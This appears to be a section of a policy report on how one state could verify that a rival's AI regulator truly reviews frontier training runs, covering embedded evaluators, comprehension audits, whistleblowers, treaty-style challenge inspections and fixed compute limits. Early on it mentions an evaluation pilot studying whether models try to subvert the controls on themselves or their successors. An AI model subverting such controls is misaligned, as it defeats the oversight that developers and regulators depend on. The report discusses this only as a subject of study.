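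OpenAI has been more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the project most relevant to successor training. Six people will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, during training and internal use.

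Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. The non-profit lab gets six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. For B, this limit on publication would be the worst of the restrictions, because the models that build successors may be the ones the company never releases.

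Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits the company for giving the groups access voluntarily, but concludes that it has not met Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems a fair reading of the terms, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

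### Observers who cannot stop a run

Amodei compared his plan to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a law school dean who studies bank regulation, rejected the comparison, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC story. Bank regulators can order a bank to drop a line of business, limit its growth, remove its managers and, in extreme cases, close it. The evaluators in Amodei's plan can investigate and report, but they have no legal power to prevent a model's training or release. Hill said she did not know what the evaluators were for without such powers. If a company picks its evaluators, limits what they see and may ignore what they find, she thinks they look much like an internal compliance department.

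Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, conceded that evaluators have no veto but said they can find risks the developer missed, put them on record, and force the company to make an informed decision before release.

Ziegler's answer is stronger for B than for the public. A's regulator can already stop the run, and B wants to find out whether it would. An observer who reports that officials approved a run over three written objections has done her job even if the run goes ahead. B could then protest, or release its own developers from their limits, while the run still had weeks to go. A's officials would know this beforehand, which might make them more careful.

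The objection still has force if B is unwilling to act. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithm auditing at Berkeley, told CNBC that an audit after which nothing happens is "audit washing". A treaty would have to specify the consequences of an adverse report. Otherwise, A could host B's observers for years, ignore them, and cite their presence as proof of good faith.

Legal power does not guarantee a good inspector either. According to 凤凰网, Hill acknowledged that resident bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses and that critics often accuse them of growing too close to the banks. Raji sees a similar danger at METR, citing suspected personal and financial ties to the industry and an almost complete lack of rotation. She wants a body independent of the companies to decide who may evaluate them and what the evaluators may examine. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic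 can revoke whatever authority METR has.

Observers from a rival state are less likely to become friends with the people they watch. But A would be more likely to suspect them of spying, and might confine them to a room where they saw very little. A treaty could give them a legal right of access, which A could not withdraw without a visible breach. A could still exclude them, as Iran excluded the IAEA's inspectors from its damaged plants, but B would at least know.

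### Asking people to explain what the AI built

The developer's staff may not understand the work they are approving, a problem peculiar to AI-driven training, and B's observers could miss it even if they watched every meeting. In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed a direct test, the *comprehension audit*, which examines the people responsible for a piece of research instead of the code or the model they produced.

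External auditors would work inside the company for an extended period. They would choose one contribution, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method, and study its code and records without telling the people responsible. They would then call those people to a meeting with too little notice for them to cram. The meeting would last perhaps ninety minutes and resemble a thesis defence. Staff could use AI tools to find and display their work, but they would have to answer the questions themselves.

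The auditors would ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails. At least one person must be able to answer for every important aspect, and the auditors would look for signs that this understanding existed when the team approved the work. They would not expect anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally knows, so a team could pass and still build a dangerous model.

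The possible grades are pass, conditional pass and fail, and one critical gap is enough to fail. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's permission to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases. Staff could appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, but the restrictions would stay in place during the appeal.

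Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in twenty would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. Random audits are therefore better for detecting that people have generally lost track of the work than for catching one badly understood change. Auditors could improve their odds by starting with contributions that seem to have had little human review.

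Some evidence suggests that the problem is real. The researchers found that in leading open-source AI projects, the volume of code had grown while human reviewers commented less per line. But fewer comments might also mean cleaner code, and open-source projects are not frontier companies. The researchers knew of no published scheme for frontier AI that requires proof of human understanding before continuing, so nobody can yet say how often a company's staff would fail. The design also relies on the company's own research and engineering leaders to enforce the pauses, and on the auditors to check that they do.

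B could put the same kind of questions to A's examiners. An official who signed the approval without reading the plan would struggle to explain which test result had worried the team most, or why the team had settled on a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. A could coach its officials, but coaching is harder when each question depends on the previous answer and the meeting is called at two days' notice. Good answers would be fairly strong evidence that the officials had assessed the plan, but much weaker evidence that their assessment determined the decision, because a well-informed official may have had orders to approve.

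### Interviews and whistleblowers

Only people who were present can tell B about an order that nobody wrote down. Asking them has a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Von Arx told NPR that interviews help outside researchers because employees point out what the researchers are missing.

Who else attends an interview matters a great deal. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct, but the official who protects the researcher from bullying would also hear every answer. OpenAI has kept some similar control over conversations with assessors it invited. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, although assessors can ask to speak to people outside the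 list.

Staff might also come forward on their own. Scher proposes secure and anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. B could use one credible tip about a sham review to decide which file to open or to justify a challenge inspection.

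An official in A who passed a review file to B would be committing espionage under the laws of almost any state, including democracies. The treaty would have to make such reports legal, and A would have to write that protection into its own law. Scher also suggests that leaders publicly encourage whistleblowing, and cites a 1973 order by the CIA director telling all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such an order is easy for a leader to give, so B should probably wait to see how A treats the first person who obeys it.

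Fear also reduces what B can learn from silence. Suppose ten officials know that a review was a sham. If each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, B has a 65 per cent chance of hearing from at least one, and years without a report would be mildly reassuring. In a state that imprisons people for such disclosures and punishes their relatives, each official's chance of reporting might be 1 per cent. B would then hear of the sham only about one time in ten, and could learn almost nothing from silence. The same fear affects interviews, since an official whose family lives in the capital will give the approved answer whether or not it is true.

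In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned about the dangers of AI, and Amodei published his pledge within days. A verifier that relied mainly on people like Coxon would learn far more about open societies than closed ones. This would give a closed state an advantage, because newspapers would report its rivals' failures while its own stayed hidden.

Lie detectors are unlikely to make up the difference. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests of all their personnel, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher would use a bad result only as a reason to investigate further. He also suggests having five or more employees from different parts of an organisation sign regular statements of compliance. A's regulator could require such statements for each review, so that a sham would require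 several people to lie in writing, but they would probably all sign in a state where refusing is dangerous.

Automation will reduce the number of human witnesses everywhere. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development, and expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, possibly all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. If a dozen people supervise several thousand agents building the next model, B can interview only those dozen, and some of them may not know what the agents did.

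## The view that states should declare training runs and be open to challenge

State A may well refuse to have inspectors from a rival, State B, in its regulator's office all year. While watching the reviews, they would also learn which of A's companies was ahead and when its next model was due. As a less intrusive alternative, A could offer to tell B about every large training run and every decision its regulator made on one, and to admit inspectors only when B disputed what it had declared. Arms control negotiators call such a visit a *challenge inspection*, which one state can demand of another at short notice if it suspects a breach.

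AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes a more ambitious proposal, in which inspectors could work alongside the staff of AI labs and data centres and question them. Washington and Beijing are far from agreeing to that. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would talk about AI, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that worries about access and verification could disrupt any such talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises the two governments to keep to a modest exchange of technical practices and not attempt an arms-control-style deal. Even among existing arms control agreements, nearly 40 per cent have no oversight, according to Uppsala University (2026). Declarations open to challenge would be much stricter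 than those agreements, and still easier for A to accept than resident observers.

### Daley's reference case

Daley sketches an agreement of this kind between the United States and China as a test case, not a draft treaty. Each state would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing on covered chips. Exceeding this threshold without declaring the run and accepting monitoring would be a breach. National law would require AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The two states would jointly govern a technical secretariat, which would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories. If the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat would ask for *managed access*, an inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The two governments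 would agree beforehand on what counted as a significant breach and on its consequences.

Each state would get warning of what the other was doing, and neither would have to stop training. Daley considers this bargain weaker than a cap on capability but still useful. It makes sense only if both states expect development to continue and neither thinks that a small, temporary lead would last. The losses from an emergency effort to catch up must also exceed what a state could gain by hiding its work. If a big enough lead would be decisive, the state in front has little reason to give warning, even if the other wants it. Daley assumes that terms acceptable to both sides exist, and he leaves out the other countries that host chips and cloud services, whose cooperation a real agreement would need.

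Daley's secretariat would check training runs but not the regulators themselves. To catch a sham review, the two states would have to extend the scheme to require declarations of their regulators' decisions.

### Declaring a regulator's decisions

A would send the secretariat a short statement each time a case moved forward. The table outlines what each statement might need to contain and how B might discover that a statement was false.

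| Declaration | What A would state | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The developer, the site, the planned computing and start date, and how much of the work AI systems would do | Chips at the site that were training before the developer filed |
| Approval | Who examined the run, which tests they ran and when, who signed, and a hash of every page in the file | No chip-hours for the tests, or a signature dated before the last test |
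| Refusal | The main reason, and what the developer would have to change | The same run at another site or under another name |
| Conditions | The limit in FLOP, the required sign-offs and pauses, and who checks them | Work that continued past the limit or through a pause |

A can lie in any of these boxes, but precise lies are easier to catch. It is almost impossible to disprove a claim that the regulator "reviewed the run thoroughly", but a claim that four examiners ran 20 tests between 4 and 16 March can be checked. A more precise declaration also requires A to fake more details and get more people to help.

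The approval should also state whether the regulator did its own tests or relied on the developer's. Rivals already have doubts about this. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong complains that when an American model is certified as safe, there is little transparency about whether the developer assessed it alone or with the institutions concerned.

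Giving a reason for a refusal isn't enough, because A's regulator could stage the refusal. A could also be required to name the chips that the developer had reserved for the run and to declare how they were used afterwards. The developer was probably serious about the run if it had set aside 30,000 chips for three months, and probably not if it had reserved none.

B would need time between the approval and the start of the run. If A's regulator approves a plan on 20 March and training begins the next day, B has one day to read the declaration and object. A waiting period of two weeks would let B raise its doubts before the developer had used any computing power, though A's companies would complain about the delay.

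### Where the suspicion would come from

The strongest precedent for a right to challenge is the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Under its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not. The requesting state must name the site, the provision that may have been broken and the information behind its concern, but it does not have to prove anything. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries worked through an imaginary case. They noted that the treaty sets no standard of evidence and that the requesting state can keep its sources secret.

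B could find grounds for a challenge in A's own declarations, such as an approval that lists tests missing from the chip records. It could also use national technical means. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that need no permission from the suspected state. B could encourage insiders to talk, look for a data centre's heat and cooling equipment in satellite images, monitor electricity use, search customs records for more chips than A's declared sites need, and have banks flag large purchases of AI hardware. Private groups can do some of this too. The Open Nuclear Network, for example, used commercial images to find new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

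A determined state could hide a data centre underground and pump the waste heat into a lake, hide it inside a power station, or buy chips through shell companies. Wasil and colleagues expect verification methods to work best against large installations and poorly when a state spreads its computing over many small sites.

All of these methods except insiders depend on the equipment being large. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips draws well over 100 megawatts, and it needs chip deliveries and a cooling plant. A review needs perhaps a dozen officials, an office and enough chips to run the tests. Satellite images can't show whether the examiners in that office are arguing over test results or copying out the developer's report. National technical means can therefore support a challenge over a run that never reached the regulator, or one that continued in a second building after reaching its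 limit, but they provide very little evidence of whether anyone examined a run.

Intercepted signals are a partial exception. If B's intelligence service recorded a minister ordering the regulator to approve a run, B would have excellent evidence but could hardly use it, because revealing the recording would show A which telephone was unsafe. Tucker's experts expected that anything a state showed the chemical treaty's 41-member Executive Council would reach the members' governments and probably leak, so they preferred press reports and other open sources. Detailed declarations would help B because it could base its request on a small discrepancy in the dates, without mentioning the recording.

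B could also ask A to explain. Members of the chemical treaty should try this first whenever possible, and a state that receives such a question has ten days to answer. If B put the question through the Executive Council and found the answer inadequate, it could ask for more, and the Council could have a group of experts examine the available information. After 60 days without a solution, B could seek a special session of all the members. States use this procedure. *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, refers to a joint request for clarification that France and others made on 5 March.

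Many governments would take a challenge without private consultation as a "slap in the face", according to Tucker, but consulting first gives a guilty state time to remove the evidence. Under an AI treaty, the advance notice would do less damage if A had already sent hashes of the file, though A could still spend the ten days coaching its officials.

### Who can stop an inspection

A right to challenge is worth little if the accused state's allies can vote the challenge down. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Executive Council members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours because the request is "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part, and Tucker points out that their missing votes count in practice for the inspection, as does every absence. The inspection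 also goes ahead if the Council doesn't meet in time.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which states adopted in 1996 but which has not entered into force, requires a vote to approve an inspection, whereas the chemical treaty requires a vote to block one. At least 30 of the 51 members of the test-ban treaty's Executive Council must vote in favour, so 22 members can prevent an inspection by voting no, abstaining or being absent. Under the chemical treaty, 11 Council members can keep an inspection from being blocked by withholding their votes.

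With only two states voting, whether an inspection goes ahead usually depends on the rule for ties. B will vote for its own request to inspect A, and A will nearly always vote against it. If a majority must approve the inspection, A has a veto. If a majority must block it, B can send inspectors as often as it likes, and A would worry that B was using them to spy or to disrupt A's companies.

One solution is a quota, which gives B an automatic right to inspect, but only a fixed number of times a year. In 1963, test-ban negotiators could not agree on whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. They also disagreed about how inspectors would work and about the treaty's wording. Daley explains that the number of inspections mattered because every visit was both a check on cheating and an opportunity for espionage.

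Invented figures can illustrate the difference between three inspections and seven. Suppose that instruments recorded 40 unexplained tremors in one year, and that one of them was a secret nuclear test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 7.5 per cent chance of visiting the right one with three inspections, and a 17.5 per cent chance with seven. If seismologists could narrow the list to ten, those chances would rise to 30 and 70 per cent, so three inspections from the shorter list would be more likely to reach the right site than seven from the full list.

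A state might also keep a test off the list by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the signal. According to Daley, opponents of a ban could assume this was easy, while supporters stressed how hard it was.

The same quotas would give B more coverage in AI, because there are fewer things to inspect. If A's regulator decides eight cases a year, B could open three of the eight files with three inspections and all but one with seven. A would probably regard seven as amounting to permanent inspection. B would also have to reserve some visits for suspected undeclared runs.

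### What inspectors could see

*Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, in the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, sets the timetable for these inspections. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. It must give them some access to the site within 108 hours of their arrival, and they may then stay for up to 84 hours unless it agrees to an extension. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006) gives the maximum time from arrival to preliminary findings as 192 hours, or eight days.

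This process would be reasonably quick for the run that began on 21 March. If B questioned the approval on 22 March, waited the full ten days for an answer and demanded an inspection on 2 April, a team that arrived the next day would finish by 11 April, three weeks into the training.

The 108 hours are more of a problem for AI than for chemicals. Inspectors at a chemical plant can watch the exits while they negotiate. They may check departing lorries but not people or their private cars, and Tucker mentions that incriminating documents could leave that way. Watching the exits would not stop a regulator's staff from deleting a file at their desks, so the treaty would have to rely on hashes or on copies that A had deposited with the secretariat under seal.

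Once inside, the team has to negotiate what it may see. The accused state must allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitution permits, but it may protect national security and secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, admit only one inspector to a room, or log off its computers. When it limits access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern by other means.

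Several of these measures would ruin an inspection of an AI review, because such a review consists almost entirely of papers and computer files. A would need a narrower list. It might cover the passages that describe a training method but leave the dates, authors, test results and examiners' objections visible. A should hash each page separately, because a document with covered passages no longer matches a hash of the whole. The inspectors could then confirm that the pages they were allowed to read were the ones that existed in March. They would still have to take the covered pages on trust, or ask one inspector, acceptable to both sides, to read them.

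Random selection is another way to limit access. In Tucker's imaginary case, the accused state offers to open 5 of the 15 rooms in a secret laboratory, chosen at random. If only one room held anything illegal, the inspectors would have a one in three chance of opening it. Some of the experts thought the method suited rows of identical storage bunkers but not a laboratory whose rooms differed. Several preferred to have the inspectors walk past all 15 rooms with the doors open and then pick five. B's inspectors could choose documents from a review file in the same way if they first saw a list of every document with its title, author and date.

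Protecting too much information can leave inspectors with an answer they cannot interpret. The chemical inspectors' software hides part of each laboratory result, and at its strictest setting shows only whether a banned substance is present. The chemist then can't tell how good the match was, or even whether the machine is working. B would be in the same position if A's computers reported only that the tests had taken place.

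Practice inspections have been more encouraging. A British official told the workshop that trials at his government's own sites had shown that every building, however sensitive, could offer some form of access. But inspectors became suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful. Private ownership also causes delays. In the United States, officials need a criminal warrant if a site's owner refuses entry, and a separate one for each owner. A large training run may involve a developer, a cloud company and the owner of the building.

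### If A refuses

A cheating state would probably keep inspectors away from the proof. Tucker's experts thought it almost certainly would, because refusing to cooperate would have milder political consequences than being caught. The 1998 US law implementing the chemical weapons treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

Whether B can learn anything from a refusal depends on the penalty for refusing. Suppose A loses 2 points through leaked secrets in any inspection and another 10 if it is exposed as a cheat, and inspectors would find a real breach 60 per cent of the time. An honest A loses 2 by letting them in. A cheating A can expect to lose 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8. Each compares that loss with the penalty for refusing.

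| Penalty for refusing | Honest A | Cheating A | What a refusal would tell B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Refuses | Nothing |
| 5 | Lets inspectors in | Refuses | That A has cheated |
| 9 | Lets inspectors in | Lets inspectors in | Neither has reason to refuse |

The middle row shows that a challenge can work even if no inspector enters the site. It stops working if A's secrets are worth much more. If an inspection leaked secrets worth 7 points, an honest A would also refuse at a penalty of 5, and B would learn nothing from the refusal. Frontier training methods may well be that valuable, so managed access matters as much as the penalty.

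Under the chemical treaty, penalties are a political decision. Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the Executive Council can tell a state to correct a problem by a deadline. If the state does not, the conference of all members can suspend some of its rights, recommend collective measures, or take a grave case to the United Nations. Trapp, who advised the treaty's negotiators and then worked for the OPCW for 13 years, finds the text vague about who decides that a state has broken the rules. He thinks the process worked well until the use of chemical weapons in Syria and in the English city of Salisbury divided the members.

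Two rivals would have no neutral majority to appeal to, so they would have to write the consequences into the agreement. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as stricter inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. For a regulator's decision, the obvious rule is that refusing inspection cancels the approval. If A did not admit inspectors by the deadline, the run would have to pause, and if it continued, B could release its own developers from their limits. B could check the chip records to see whether the run had stopped.

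### A right that no state had used

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty came into force, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

This could be a sign of success. The negotiators meant challenge inspections to deter states from making weapons at undeclared sites, and a state that expects inspectors within days may decide not to try. Such deterrence leaves no record, so nobody can count the secret factories it prevented.

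But if deterrence were the main reason, states should also have had few complaints, and they have had many. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser had asked for an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) examines why the United States, if it knew enough about Syria's chemical sites to bomb them in 2018, had not sent inspectors there instead. Ukraine has reported more than 10,000 breaches since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The treaty has a separate procedure for investigating the use of chemical weapons, but no state had requested such an investigation by July 2025 either.

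The political consequences of demanding an inspection explain these cases better. A government that demands one makes a public accusation, risks exposing its sources and invites a challenge in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim that they have cleared it. States have also found a less confrontational substitute in special missions, which the OPCW has sent to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom without any state invoking the formal right to demand an inspection.

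Challenge inspections become harder to request the longer they go unused. After five years, Tucker's experts already felt that nobody could describe one as a normal part of the treaty, and that people would expect the first to expose a clear violation. States also neglect the practical arrangements. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had given it no information about radio frequencies. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that the organisation is missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States has not paid.

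An AI treaty could avoid some of this by making the visits routine. Tucker's experts wanted one or two challenge inspections a year, and the Arms Control Association (2021) also urged members to establish a precedent. A and B could go further and agree that each must inspect three of the other's reviews every year, whether or not it suspects anything. B's request for a file would then not be an accusation, and A could not tell whether B had picked the file at random or because of an intercepted call. A would have to accept visits even when B had no suspicions, which is part of what it wanted to avoid. But three 84-hour visits would take ten and a half days a year, while a resident observer would be there all year.

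## The view that fixed limits should replace case-by-case approval

Even with audits, resident observers and challenge inspections, country B still has to judge what officials in country A were thinking. Some researchers would prefer an agreement that doesn't depend on what those officials think. If the two countries agree to limit the amount of computing used to train any model, no official has to decide whether a particular run is safe, and B only has to find out whether anyone exceeded the limit.

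The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for fixed limits in 1974, when they agreed to cap their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite that treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) because a numerical limit avoids arguments over what words mean. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

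### The limits in the 2025 draft

The rules depend mainly on the size of the training run.

| Computing used | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Between 10²² FLOP and those limits | Allowed with advance notice and written approval |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without notice or approval |

The ban's limit on training compute is below what frontier models used in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Companies could keep running those models but not build bigger ones.

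The draft also controls chips. Within 120 days, owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Large data centres could stay where they were. States would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of an undeclared cluster just under the limit could hardly complete a banned run.

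A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections and propose changes to the limits. An Executive Council would oversee it, at first consisting only of the United States and China, each with a veto. Anyone who broke the training limits without the technical body's permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, so one country would not have to prove what another had intended.

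### Two links instead of four

If runs of 10²⁵ FLOP are banned, A's regulator can't rubber-stamp one because it has no power to approve it. The ban removes the assessment and decision steps, which B found hardest to confirm. A still has to submit a declaration of its chips and what they are used for, and it still has to enforce the limit. B can check both against the compute ledger. A minister's private telephone call would matter only if it led to chips being used for forbidden work, which B could look for. The limit is also the same whether people or AI agents design the run.

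Methods for recognising training would become more useful too, because hardly any large data centre would still have a reason to train anything big.

But a low limit requires a much more accurate ledger. The data centre in the earlier example, with 100,000 chips, performed 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If 1 per cent of that work were missing from the ledger, the gap would be three times the limit. B would have to account for 99.7 per cent of the work to rule out a single banned run. The draft puts this burden on A by requiring the owner to switch off any set of chips whose use the technical body can't confirm. The body could also require slower connections between chips, since training needs them to exchange far more data than inference does. Both measures would be expensive for a company with paying customers.

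The draft is weaker on challenge inspections. It allows up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory.

### Approval below the ban

The draft brings back case-by-case approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would show the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the computing needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing before it began, and either side could refuse or demand changes.

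If A and B are those two countries, B doesn't need to trust A's regulator, because B's own inspector can reject a project. But A has to give its main rival a veto over its companies' medium-sized projects. B might use the veto to hold back a competitor, and A could retaliate against B's companies. Other countries would have no inspector at the site and would have to trust the two that did.

The inspectors would work partly from a list of permitted training techniques. Comparing code with a list takes less judgement than deciding whether a run is safe, but somebody still has to choose what goes on the list and decide when a modified technique counts as a new one. The technical body could also pause a run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", but the draft doesn't specify how to measure these. There would be many runs to judge, because a university or small company with 16 H100s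 could cross the lower threshold in about a week.

Exemptions from the ban would still require judgement. The head of the technical body could allow training runs above the limit for medical technology, self-driving vehicles or anything else considered safe, unless the United States or China objected. A developer might try to get an exemption by presenting a general-purpose model as a medical one.

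### How the limit ages

Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, then *t* years after signing, a run at the limit would produce a model that would originally have needed

10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP

To keep the permitted models equally capable, the states would have to lower the limit to 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ. The table also shows a tenfold yearly improvement, a figure invented to illustrate what might happen if AI sped up the research.

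| Years after signing | Threefold: a run at the limit equals | Threefold: limit needed | Tenfold: a run at the limit equals | Tenfold: limit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 10²⁵ | 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 10²⁶ | 10²² |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² | 10²⁸ | 10²⁰ |

The cluster limit would have to fall as well. At the threefold rate, a limit of 16 H100s would drop to less than one within three years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor people's home computers. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, which is equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

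The pace appears to have increased. OpenAI recently published its models' error in predicting unseen text, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Larger training runs could explain some of that, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of better methods.

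A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, which this report used in earlier examples, already looks high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to Anthropic's disclosure that it had trained most of its 2026 models with no more than that, and called this bad news for treaties that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that because the disclosure covers only "most" models, the company's strongest ones may have used more. Even so, a treaty with that limit would have allowed several models that advanced the frontier.

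The draft includes a procedure for updating its limits as training methods improve. The technical body would test permitted models to see what a given amount of computing could now achieve. In an emergency, its head could change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which either the United States or China could block the change. Someone would still have to judge how far to lower the limit, and a state that had just found a better method would have a strong reason to object.

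### Restricting the research

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes a fixed limit outdated, so that the limit lasts longer. The ban in their draft covers research on methods that would "significantly increase" the capabilities of general-purpose models or "dramatically reduce" the computing they need, as well as research on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. The technical body would decide which research is banned, but each country would have its own agency to explain the rules and punish offenders. Country B would then need to know whether country A's agency had punished anyone, which is much like the problem the fixed limit was supposed to remove.

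Scher's catalogue of June 2026 shows how much checking this would take. Its 28 mechanisms fall into four groups. Eight, including whistleblowers, international search warrants and sting operations, are for finding secret projects. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves high-risk, where auditors might work on site and inspectors might oversee monitoring software on employees' computers. Five check what declared chips are doing, for instance by scanning the questions people ask AI models for signs of banned research. The other three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading, which Scher acknowledges is not verification in the usual sense.

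Three of the 28 resemble what a regulator does. Under one of them, *pre-registration*, researchers would file their plans before starting work. This would catch accidental breaches and make deliberate ones harder to excuse, since a banned project could go ahead only if the reviewers had misclassified it or the researchers had hidden it. American universities already review studies on human subjects in advance. But the results of research are hard to predict, so an honest reviewer could approve a plan that turned out to be dangerous.

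In a *review of training code*, verifiers would look for unfamiliar methods in the code that developers run on monitored chips. A secret laboratory might invent a method on a few hidden chips, but it would probably want a large cluster to make full use of it, and the review could catch it there. Software could read the code and report only suspected breaches, which would protect trade secrets. The verifiers would then have to make sure nobody could fool the software and it had checked all the code.

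*Attestations* are compliance statements signed by five or more employees, in this case declaring that no banned research is under way or planned. Scher models them on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that makes executives personally certify their company's accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. Attestations are cheap, but he expects them to fail against a highly competent adversary.

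Code review looks the most useful of the three to B, because B can check the submitted code by repeating part of the training, as it would for the compute ledger. The other two, pre-registration and attestations, depend on people describing their own work honestly.

AI that can do research makes this harder. Scher and colleagues wanted a treaty before that point, because afterwards states would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not clearly capable enough to make this necessary. A year later, by Anthropic's measure, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research. Under a ban on large training runs, models like that could still run and look for better methods on chips that A had declared for ordinary use.

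### The case for leaving it to a regulator

People who favour a regulator's discretion argue that the size of a training run is a poor guide to its danger. A limit can stop a large, harmless weather model and allow a small model trained to break into computers. Scher and colleagues largely concede this. They would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit computing power instead.

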